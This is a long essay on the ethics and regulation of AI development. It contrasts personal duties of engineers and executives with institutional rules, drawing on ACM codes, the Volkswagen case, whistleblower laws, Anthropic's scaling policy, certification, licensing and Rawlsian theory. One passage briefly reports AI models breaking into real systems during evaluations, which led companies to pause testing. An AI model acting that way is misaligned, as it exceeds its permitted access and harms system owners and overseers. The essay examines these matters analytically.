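One objection to Heath's view is that its standard, economic efficiency, might allow a company to expose people to a small risk of death without their consent if the benefits were large enough. Anyone who thinks people have a right to refuse such risks will want a stricter rule. His view is also hard to apply to lobbying, since a company that opposes a bill can nearly always say that the bill is badly written, and sometimes it is. A company that sincerely objects on these grounds should be able to propose another way to fix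 the same problem, even if the alternative would cost it money.

### How a personal norm differs from a regulation

Unlike a regulation, an ethical duty doesn't need an authority to enforce it. ACM can expel a member who breaks its code, but the member could keep working, because software engineers generally don't need a licence. An engineer would have a duty not to lie about her tests even if she had never heard of ACM.

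People may also reasonably demand less evidence before accepting a burden themselves than before imposing it on others. Lockwood quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that a "credible risk of danger" was enough for him and his company to bear significant costs. He added that regulation forces "a wide range of actors to bear economic costs", and he worried about rules that waste time without improving safety. This is a fair reason to be more careful about passing a law than about changing one's own conduct. But leaving a danger unregulated also imposes a risk on other people, who may have had no say in it.

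Intentions matter more in judging a person than in judging a rule. Suppose two engineers stay at a company they both consider reckless. One hopes to fix its security, while the other is waiting until he can sell his shares. If they do the same work, a regulator has little reason to treat them differently. But their colleagues might reasonably trust only the first to object the next time the company does something reckless.

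A person can also share the blame for someone else's wrong, which philosophers call complicity. An engineer who draws the charts for a safety report she knows is false is complicit in the deception, even if she wrote none of the text. A colleague who runs the company's email system is not complicit just because the report went out by email. Complicity depends on what each person knew and how directly their work served the deception. It also matters how easily they could have refused, so a junior engineer who might lose her visa deserves more understanding than a vice-president.

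### Whether codes change what people do

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the ACM code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told 78 of them, chosen at random, that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the other 90 only that the company had strong ethical standards.

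Everyone then considered 11 situations and, for each, chose between two actions or answered "unsure". Seven came from problems programmers had posted on an online forum, and four from an earlier study of company codes. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any situation, among either students or professionals. Leaving out two students who had apparently not read the full code did not change this result.

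One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly during inspections. Of the 105 professionals, 42 said they would write software to evade the test, as did 12 of the 63 students. Among the professionals, 43% of those who saw the code of ethics said they would do so, compared with 38% of those who did not see it.

That gap could easily be due to chance, but with groups this small, the results are compatible with anything from a 13-point fall in the share to a 24-point rise, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect. It also compared the ACM code with a general statement about ethics, and a comparison with no mention of ethics might have shown a larger effect. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what people said they would do, and that real decisions rarely have only two options.

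In the Volkswagen case, 19 students mentioned the real scandal when asked whether they recognised any news stories. None of them would have written the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that teaching developers about notorious cases might work better than giving them a code of ethics. This evidence is tentative because the study did not assign students to learn about the scandal, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways.

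Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies, mostly from other fields, in which people made fewer unethical choices when there was a code, and two that found no effect. Later research on software has mostly asked practitioners about their work. For *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51. They concluded that companies do too little to build ethical guidelines into daily work, which would help explain the experiment's result, but they didn't repeat the experiment.

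A code may also help people argue with their bosses, which the experiment could not measure because its participants had none. Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code* quotes a young programmer's reaction to the ACM code: "Now I know what to tell my boss". The code might not change the engineer's mind about the form, but it could make her refusal look less like a personal quarrel with her manager. On the present evidence, though, a government shouldn't rely on a code in place of an audit law.

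### "If I leave, someone worse takes my place"

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. If only results matter, George should probably take the job. Williams thought this reasoning ignored the importance of George spending his working life on a project he believes is wrong.

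Jacob Coxon, who researched how to train AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, faced a similar choice and resigned in September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post that Nolan quotes. He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger but raced ahead because they thought no rival would be as responsible as they were.

Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with much of this while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

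The replacement argument is partly right. Suppose an engineer would catch six serious faults in her company's models this year, and her replacement would catch five. If she leaves, one more fault gets through. That is a reason to stay, but a weaker one than she might think if she counted all six.

The argument that someone worse would take the job is much weaker for people who make models more powerful. A worse replacement could be less careful or less skilled, and a less skilled one would slow the company down. A researcher who thinks development is too fast might do more good by leaving such a job to someone less able.

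It also assumes that leaving only creates a vacancy. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Within days, the heads of the largest AI companies called for slower development. His resignation may have contributed, but nobody can say how much, because hundreds of AI company employees had already made a related request in July. Hubinger and Marks also had influence because they had stayed and could confirm from inside the company that its researchers were worried.

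A sound argument for keeping the job doesn't justify everything the job involves. Signing a false form is still lying, even if a colleague would otherwise have signed it. Someone who stays to prevent something worse can use that reason to excuse every later compromise. She can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her leave, and by telling someone who will remind her.

### When no one person causes the harm

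Many people take part in releasing a dangerous model. One team chooses the data, another runs half the tests, a manager collects signatures, and the chief executive sets the date. Each can say that any resulting harm wouldn't have happened without the others. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980).

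Thompson asked whether each person contributed to the outcome, and whether that person acted knowingly and freely. He rejected the common responses of blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, because both overlook what particular people did. An engineer who prepared data a year earlier, with no reason to expect trouble, would have a good excuse, but a manager who knew the tests were unfinished would not.

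Small contributions to harm can still be serious. The philosopher Jonathan Glover, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), imagined 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no bandit does any villager noticeable harm, but the whole village goes hungry. It would be absurd to conclude that none of the bandits did anything wrong. An engineer who removes one minor safety check is in a similar position if she knows that dozens of colleagues are doing the same.

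Groups also make it easier to stay silent. Suppose five people know that the tests are unfinished, and each has only a 20% chance of speaking up because someone else might do it. The chance that nobody speaks up is about one in three. If the company instead made one of them answerable for the tests, and she had a 90% chance of speaking up, the chance of silence would fall to one in ten even if the others never spoke. Executives decide who is answerable for what, so they bear much of the blame when nobody is answerable.

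Speaking up inside the company may not be enough. McNamara and colleagues note that Volkswagen's engineers raised objections with managers but did not take them to the authorities. The extra pollution caused an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States. Objecting was better than staying silent, but once the managers had ignored the objections, the engineers had a reason to go to the authorities.

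AI agents now do some of the work too. Developers instruct these agents through configuration files. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examined 40,079 of these files and found that about 39% included statements related to ethics, such as privacy or reliability requirements. The statements mainly concerned people involved in developing the software rather than the public, and nobody has tested whether the agents follow them. The joint ACM and IEEE code makes software engineers responsible for finding and reporting errors in software they work on, so an engineer who hands her tests to an agent still has to check the results before she signs.

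### "If we slow down alone, a rival wins"

Executives can stop a release, so it isn't enough for them to warn of the danger. Their usual defence is that stopping alone would only help a competitor. This is somewhat persuasive, since in the two-developer game a careful company with a fast rival gets the lowest payoff.

Many of the people who build AI accept this argument. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" (Mowshowitz reproduces it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone down. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but the signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so endorsing it committed the companies to very little. A 2025 letter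 with over 50,000 signatories had gone much further and called for a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that developers could build it safely (Center for AI Safety quotes the text).

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of extinction from AI, thought the July letter was too mild. He wrote that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed this much about its safety. The comparison shows how far AI companies are from the usual standards of engineering. But AI executives say they fear that if they stop, a competitor will build something more dangerous, and closing a bridge doesn't have that effect.

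Amodei (2026) went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing on September 12 that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He had earlier called the idea of substantially slowing AI untenable. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon agreed in social media posts. But OpenAI had begun training a new model on August 28, and it told reporters that the model was significantly more powerful than its best released model.

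This isn't necessarily hypocrisy. A fishing captain can sincerely ask for a limit on everyone's catch and keep fishing until there is one. But he can't consistently lobby against the limit when a legislature proposes it, or tell people that his own fishing does no harm. Executives who use the rival argument are in the same position. If competition prevents them from being careful, they should support rules that bind all competitors.

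By that standard, the record is mixed but improving. OpenAI, which opposed California's stricter bill in 2024, supported parts of the FRONTIER Act in September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal requirement of third-party assessment. In November, Amodei published principles for legislation. They include audits, evaluators inside the companies and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Supporting a principle commits a company to less than supporting a bill, so what the companies' lobbyists do when Congress votes will be better evidence.

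The argument also depends on how close the rival is. A developer with a six-month lead could spend two months on extra testing and still be first. Short pauses are possible. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their evaluations after their models broke into real systems that summer, and neither company lost its place at the frontier.

A long pause is more difficult. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) quotes Amodei's view that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states would then build AI first. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that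 failed, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing.

They disagree mainly about facts, such as how long safety research will take and whether China would make a deal. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Someone relying on the rival argument ought to set that kind of limit, but it would mean more if Amodei specified what evidence would change his mind. Hubinger has already said Anthropic has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

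A company that fears being the only one to slow down can promise to slow down if its rivals do. It gives up nothing if they refuse. Google and OpenAI employees used similar reasoning in a letter about military AI, accusing the US government of trying to divide the companies. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their argument that the strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

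After September 12, the heads of four leading AI companies knew one another's public positions, but they still needed a way to check that everyone was keeping the promise. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, also pointed out that companies may break antitrust law if they agree among themselves to slow down. Executives can't remove that obstacle by themselves, but they can publish the terms they would accept and ask the government for permission to coordinate.

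## Where legal rules and personal duties overlap

Some AI rules work only if particular people behave well. A whistleblower law prevents no harm until an employee decides to speak up, and a law that enforces a company's safety promises does little if the executives promise very little. In such cases, the outcome test applies to the rule, and ethical norms apply to what each person does under it.

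### Whistleblowers

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million of his equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a right to warn the public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

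California's frontier AI law, SB 53, partly fills this gap. Any employee may report a violation of the law, such as a false safety claim or an unreported incident, to the government. But only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, may report a danger that breaks no law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this group could include everyone who works on information security or just a few members of the safety team. Contractors have no protection, although companies often hire them to test models. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the law.

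The danger must also involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*.

Suppose the engineer with the half-finished hacking tests worked in California. SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack directed by a criminal doesn't count, however much damage it does. If her company had promised in its legally required framework to finish such tests before release, she could report the broken promise. Without such a promise or a false public statement by the company, SB 53 probably wouldn't protect her.

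An employee who qualifies gets fairly strong protection in court. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway, according to the law's text on FindLaw. Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, give monthly updates to those who report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. However, the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, and the Institute for Law & AI expects companies will often be able to work out who sent an anonymous report.

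The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more people, including contractors, volunteers and job applicants, as well as relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation. It has applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2026. The directive protects people who report illegal acts, rather than danger in general. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the models' risks, so ignoring a serious danger may be illegal. The directive can also protect someone who goes public about an imminent danger, which SB 53 does not explicitly do.

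In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups backed the bill. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, but that month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

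| | California SB 53 | EU directive | Proposed US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has protection** | All employees for reports of violations, but only some for reports of danger | Employees, contractors, volunteers, job applicants and others | Employees, and also contractors under the defence bill amendment |
| **What they may report** | Violations of law and catastrophic risks | Violations of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act | Violations of law and substantial, specific dangers |
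| **If the company retaliates** | Damages, court orders and legal fees | Remedies under each country's law, with the burden of proof on the employer | The job back and double back pay |

The outcome test for a whistleblower law is how many serious problems it brings to light, minus the harm from false alarms. In the earlier example, five people know that the tests are unfinished, and each has a 20% chance of speaking up, so the chance that nobody does is about 33%. If legal protection raised each person's chance of speaking up to 40%, the chance of silence would fall to about 8%.

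Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that protection alone may not have such a large effect. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in industries without such rewards, though health care may differ in other ways. SB 53 and Grassley's bill compensate people who suffer retaliation but don't pay them to come forward.

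Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, and said the two events were unrelated. Sayidali and colleagues argue that cases like this discourage other employees, whatever the reason for the firing. In October, after more firings at OpenAI, Koch argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that relying on the companies was dangerous.

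A good whistleblower law changes what people can fairly expect of an employee. Someone who would lose her career by speaking up has a much better excuse for silence than someone the law reliably protects. But even a protected employee has to judge whether her evidence justifies an accusation.

### Executives who sign for the truth

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its safety framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Late amendments exempted reasonable statements made in good faith and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The company pays any penalty, and executives don't have to sign anything personally.

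American law is much stricter about company accounts. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every public company to certify that they have read each quarterly and annual report, that to their knowledge it contains no important falsehood, and that they have checked the company's internal controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can get up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the violation is wilful.

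California came close to a similar rule for AI. The original version of SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made a senior officer certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The bill's author replaced the criminal penalty with civil penalties before the legislature passed it.

The evidence that certification improved company accounts is mixed. In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem examined the first certifications, which regulators demanded from the largest companies in the summer of 2002. Share prices barely reacted, whether or not a company's executives certified on time. Beverly Hirtle, however, found small gains for banks in a 2006 study. Both studies measured what investors learned from the signatures, not whether executives became more honest.

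*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), by Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys, is more informative about honesty. It estimates how much companies manipulated their profits through accounting choices, such as understating bad debts. This manipulation rose until 2002 and then fell, but companies increasingly raised their reported profits by changing how they operated, for example by cutting research to meet a quarterly target. An executive can truthfully certify accounts that show such a cut.

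This study can't isolate the effect of the signature, because the same law tightened the rules for auditors and the scandals had frightened executives and investors. At most, it suggests that certification helped as part of a larger package, and that some of the bad behaviour moved elsewhere.

An executive's signature on false accounts also doesn't guarantee a conviction. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face charges under the certification rule. Several of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in a fraud of about $2.7 billion. His lawyers argued that the finance chiefs had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

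An AI certification law would work best for checkable facts, such as "Every test listed in our framework finished before release." A chief executive who had to sign that sentence would probably ask the engineer to sign a form too, as many executives do with the managers who prepare their accounts. He would then have a strong reason to want her form to be accurate, or at least to want someone to blame if it wasn't. Certifying that a model is safe would mean much less, because AI safety has no agreed standards like those accountants use for profits.

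Judging such a law by its effects means asking how many false reports and rushed releases it prevents, but people have a duty not to sign a false statement however many it prevents.

### Promises that executives write for themselves

Company safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how they became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. California's SB 53 makes large developers follow the frameworks they publish, so executives at these companies write part of the rule that the state enforces against them.

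Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it will do only under certain competitive conditions. The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026, after Anthropic had dropped its earlier promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

| What Anthropic promises | Condition |
|---|---|
| Keep its present protections against chemical and biological weapons misuse, or improve them | None |
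| Publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months | None |
| Investigate staff reports that it has broken the policy, and protect the people who make them | None |
| Commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year | None |
| Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one |
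| Match or exceed competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument |
| Make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safety measure, without necessarily delaying | The measure would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor |

A "highly capable" model here means one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that coincides with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. The policy also includes a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

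Most of the unconditional promises concern information and procedure, while the promises to delay depend on what rivals are doing. In a close race with at least one careless competitor, Anthropic would have neither a clear lead nor evidence that everyone else was being careful. The policy would then not require a delay, even though competition puts the most pressure on safety in such a race. Anthropic's reason is that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace.

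The policy does leave the company free to pause in other circumstances. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also disclosed a delay in training. He deserves credit for a costly precaution. But a voluntary pause is a weak institution, because the people who started it can end it whenever they like.

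SB 53 doesn't automatically make every promise in the policy enforceable. According to a footnote, Anthropic meets its obligations under laws such as SB 53 through separate compliance documents. If Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in the policy, the attorney general might have to rely on the ban on false statements, for example by showing that Anthropic had claimed to be keeping the promise. A company may also change its legal framework if it publishes a justification.

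Making a company's safety promises legally enforceable can lead it to promise less, as can auditing it against them. Suppose a company promises ten safety tests before each release but runs only six when nobody enforces the promise. With enforcement, it might run all ten. But if its lawyers cut the promise to five, the company can keep it by running five tests, one fewer than before. A legal minimum for what the company's safety framework must contain would prevent this.

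An executive's conduct needs a different test, based on the reason for a decision. An executive can reasonably lower a promise because new evidence shows that a safeguard is useless, but not because the company is about to miss it. Anthropic says it will try to avoid weakening its safety goals just because it can't meet them. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the directors. This gives the board and the trust a chance to ask why a change is being proposed.

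### Lobbying for the rules that will bind the lobbyist

Executives and employees also help choose the laws that will apply to them. In Rawls's terms, they are then reformers of a practice rather than players in it, so they too ought to judge a proposed law by its predicted effects. While a legislature is debating an audit law, a chief executive may argue that audits cost too much for what they prevent, but once the law binds him, he must not skip an audit because it seems pointless that year.

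Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy of regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture. Even if those accusations were fair, a bill Anthropic supported could still be good, but legislators would have reason to check the company's claims more carefully.

Honesty matters here because legislators get much of their information from the industry. Suppose a lobbyist asks an engineer how long a proposed test would take. She thinks six weeks, but he wants her to say six months. If she agrees, the false figure may enter the government's cost estimate, and officials will then reject or weaken the rule on bad evidence. Her lie would do more damage than an ordinary exaggeration because it would corrupt the method society uses to choose its rules.

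Consistency is another reasonable test. Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025 and later circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considered the draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because of that override. A company can sincerely prefer one national rule to many state ones, so these two positions don't prove bad faith. But it should be willing to defend in public what it proposes in private. Amodei did publish his principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

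Employees don't have to share their employer's position. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed. Their letter showed him that people who understood the technology disagreed with their employers. He vetoed the bill anyway, and nobody can tell how many votes such a letter changes.

### Licences for individual engineers

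A government could also license the people who build AI models, as American states license civil engineers. To get a licence, a civil engineer usually has to earn an approved degree, work under supervision for about four years and pass two exams. Once licensed, she can put her seal on the plans for a bridge, and she is personally responsible for the plans she seals. If she seals plans that she knows are unsafe, a state board can take away her licence.

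Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, made a milder suggestion in 2023, telling the BBC that people who work closely with powerful systems should perhaps need certification and should have ethical training.

A licence would strengthen the engineer's position on Friday, because she could tell her manager that signing might end her career. The colleague who would otherwise have signed an hour later would face the same risk, which weakens the argument that refusing makes no difference.

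A large company could look for a more compliant engineer to sign. Suppose it employs 20 licensed engineers, and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing to sign off on unfinished tests. The chance that at least one will agree is 88%. A good law would therefore require the company to name the engineer responsible for each model in advance and to report any refusal.

American states have tried licensing software engineers, with little success. A national exam began in 2013, but only 81 people had taken it by the time the organisers dropped it in 2019. Few employers required the licence, and many states exempt engineers who work on their employer's products. In 1999, the computing society ACM opposed licensing software engineers because it thought licensing was premature and doubted that it would make software more reliable.

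That objection still applies to AI. An exam for bridge engineers can test established methods of calculating loads, but researchers still disagree about how to show that an advanced model is safe. A 2015 White House report on licensed occupations also found that stricter licensing often raised prices, while most studies detected no improvement in quality. A duty to sign for particular facts seems more promising for now, because it doesn't require agreement on what every AI engineer should know.

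### How a fine can weaken a norm

Laws can change people's sense of duty as well as their incentives. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. If parents missed the 4 p.m. deadline for collecting their children, a teacher had to stay behind.

For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late parents. Six of the centres, chosen at random, then began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child they collected more than ten minutes late. The monthly fee was about 1,400 shekels. The other four centres changed nothing.

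Lateness at the six centres rose over the next few weeks and settled at almost twice its original level, with no similar rise at the other four. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine, but parents went on arriving late as often as they had under the fine.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have stopped seeing lateness as an imposition on the teacher and started seeing it as a service they could buy. Or they may not have known how the centre would react to lateness, and learned from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. If the second explanation is right, a much larger fine might have worked. The study can't settle this because every fine was the same size, and it covered only ten centres in one city.

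The result only partly applies to AI companies. Many parents probably felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but a company with a legal department already treats fines as a cost, so there is less guilt for a fine to remove. Its engineers and managers can still feel guilty, though. A manager who used to worry about releasing a model before the tests were complete may come to see it as an ordinary business decision once he learns that the company has set aside $1 million for the penalty.

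SB 53's $10,000 penalty for retaliating against a whistleblower is the closest match to the day-care fine. For a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, the penalty is 0.002% of that revenue, so executives could easily see it as the price of getting rid of a critic. The employee's right to sue for damages is the greater deterrent.

A legal threshold can weaken a norm too. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53's definition suggests that a risk of 49 deaths isn't serious enough to report. Staff trained on this definition might stop worrying about smaller risks. The ban on false statements could also discourage honesty. In a discussion of *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, one commenter argued that a company's safest way to comply is to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The exemption for reasonable, good-faith statements reduces this problem, as do the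 reports companies must publish anyway.

Laws can also strengthen norms, sometimes with even smaller fines. Several Swiss cantons used to fine people a trivial sum for not voting. Patricia Funk found in *Is There an Expressive Function of Law?* (2007) that turnout fell significantly when cantons abolished the requirement to vote. The fine was too small to have made many people vote, so they probably voted because they took the law as a sign that voting was a duty.

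The wording and consequences of an AI law may therefore matter as much as the size of the fine. An engineer can cite a clear legal duty when she refuses to violate it, without having to persuade her manager that the duty exists. Legislators can also make sure that paying the fine doesn't entitle a company to keep breaking the rule. A company that released a model before finishing its promised tests should have to pay the fine and withdraw the model until it finishes them.

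## Whether institutions and persons should be judged by different standards

Judging an AI law means predicting its effects, but we usually judge a manager by whether he kept his promises and told the truth. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference is fundamental. Farrelly (2005), in *Dualism, Incentives and the Demands of Rawlsian Justice*, defines dualism as the view that designing institutions and guiding personal conduct require different kinds of principle "at the fundamental level". Monists think the same basic principles govern both.

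A monist can still give legislators and engineers different rules, just as a hospital gives surgeons and cleaners different instructions for the same purpose. Monists and dualists disagree about what ultimately justifies those rules.

### Rawls and the basic structure

By 1971 Rawls had gone well beyond his earlier distinction between practices and the acts that fall under them. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999, revised edition) applies justice first to the "basic structure" of society, meaning its constitution, legal system and economy taken together. Everyone must have the same basic liberties. Economic inequalities are acceptable only if people can compete for the better positions on fair terms and the inequalities benefit the worst-off. Individuals have their own duties, such as keeping promises, helping people in danger and supporting just institutions, but they don't have to apply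 the principles about inequality to each thing they buy or sell.

Rawls's main reason for judging institutions and persons by different standards was that fair deals can together produce an unfair society. Suppose everyone starts with a fair share and makes only honest agreements. After a few generations, a few families may own most of the wealth, and their children may get the best schools and the most political influence, even though no buyer or seller did anything wrong or could have foreseen the result. Tax and inheritance laws can correct this because they apply to everyone all the time. Rawls compared them to the draft in professional basketball, which keeps teams evenly matched by giving the weakest ones the first choice of new players, so that each team can simply try to win.

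He also pointed out that people do not choose the institutions they are born into, which shape their ambitions and skills as well as their incomes.

The AI industry could develop in a similar way. Every cloud contract and job offer might be fair, and two companies might still own most of the world's computing power in ten years. On Rawls's view, preventing that is a job for competition law. An engineer with an offer from one of the two companies doesn't have to calculate how her choice will affect the market.

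Rawls, however, did not judge institutions by the outcome test. He rejected adding up everyone's gains and losses, so he would not have accepted an AI law that took away some people's basic liberties because the money it saved others outweighed the loss.

### Goodin on the morality of officials

Robert Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), comes much closer to the outcome test. He argues that the features that make utilitarianism unattractive in private life are virtues in a public official. One is impartiality, since a father who cared no more about his own children than about strangers' children would be a bad father, but an official who favoured her own would be corrupt. Another is calculation, which people don't want behind a friend's kindness but do want from officials before they act.

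Officials also lack the information to treat each person individually. Goodin's example is a law that requires seat belts. Belts will trap a few people in burning cars but save far more, and legislators can't know in advance who will be in which group, so they have to choose one rule for everyone by its average effects. General rules are also useful because people can plan around them and mostly apply them without help from the police.

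Governments can also divide a burden among many people. A conscientious person who gives to famine relief may feel obliged to keep giving until she is nearly poor herself, because so many others give nothing. If the government makes everyone contribute, she can do her part by giving much less. A developer that runs expensive safety tests while its rivals run none is in a similar position, and an audit law could spread the burden across all of them.

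These are good reasons for officials to think about results, but they also apply to some people outside government. The chief executive of an AI company also makes decisions that affect millions of strangers whom she knows only as averages. Goodin's reasoning suggests that when she sets a general policy on releases, she should think much as a regulator would. *Public Service Utilitarianism as a Role Responsibility* (Goodin 1998) extends the duty to citizens and voters. The engineer would then have to judge an audit law by its results when she votes, even though she follows a simple rule against lying at work.

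Goodin also isn't a dualist at the fundamental level. He writes of utilitarianism in private life that "It is right there, too, after a fashion." He thinks people get better results in private by following good rules and developing good character than by calculating the effects of each act. So his argument supports different decision methods for officials and private persons, and a monist could accept nearly all of it.

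### Murphy's case for one set of principles

Murphy (1998) argues in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice* that any fundamental principle for designing institutions also applies to people's conduct. He starts from the idea that institutions matter because of what they do for people. They are usually the most efficient way to achieve justice, since a tax can reach everyone and saves each taxpayer from working out whom to help. This efficiency is a practical reason to divide the work between institutions and people, but it doesn't show that their ultimate aims differ, and it stops applying when a person could do more good directly.

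Suppose an engineer has 100 spare hours this year. If she spends them campaigning for an audit law that would prevent 10,000 serious faults, she raises its chance of passing by one in 100,000, which prevents a tenth of a fault on average. If she tests freely available models instead, she will find two serious faults and get them fixed. Murphy's reasoning favours the testing. A dualist who says that justice only requires her to support and improve institutions would have to call the testing generous rather than a duty of justice. That seems odd, since the law's purpose is to get faults fixed.

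The best reply is that personal life contains values that aren't means of achieving justice. A mother who reads to her daughter isn't doing it as an efficient way to improve literacy. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler has defended a division of moral labour on roughly these grounds. But Murphy doesn't have to deny that such values exist, because a monist can recognise a principle of loyalty to one's family as long as it also counts in the design of institutions, for example in a law on parental leave.

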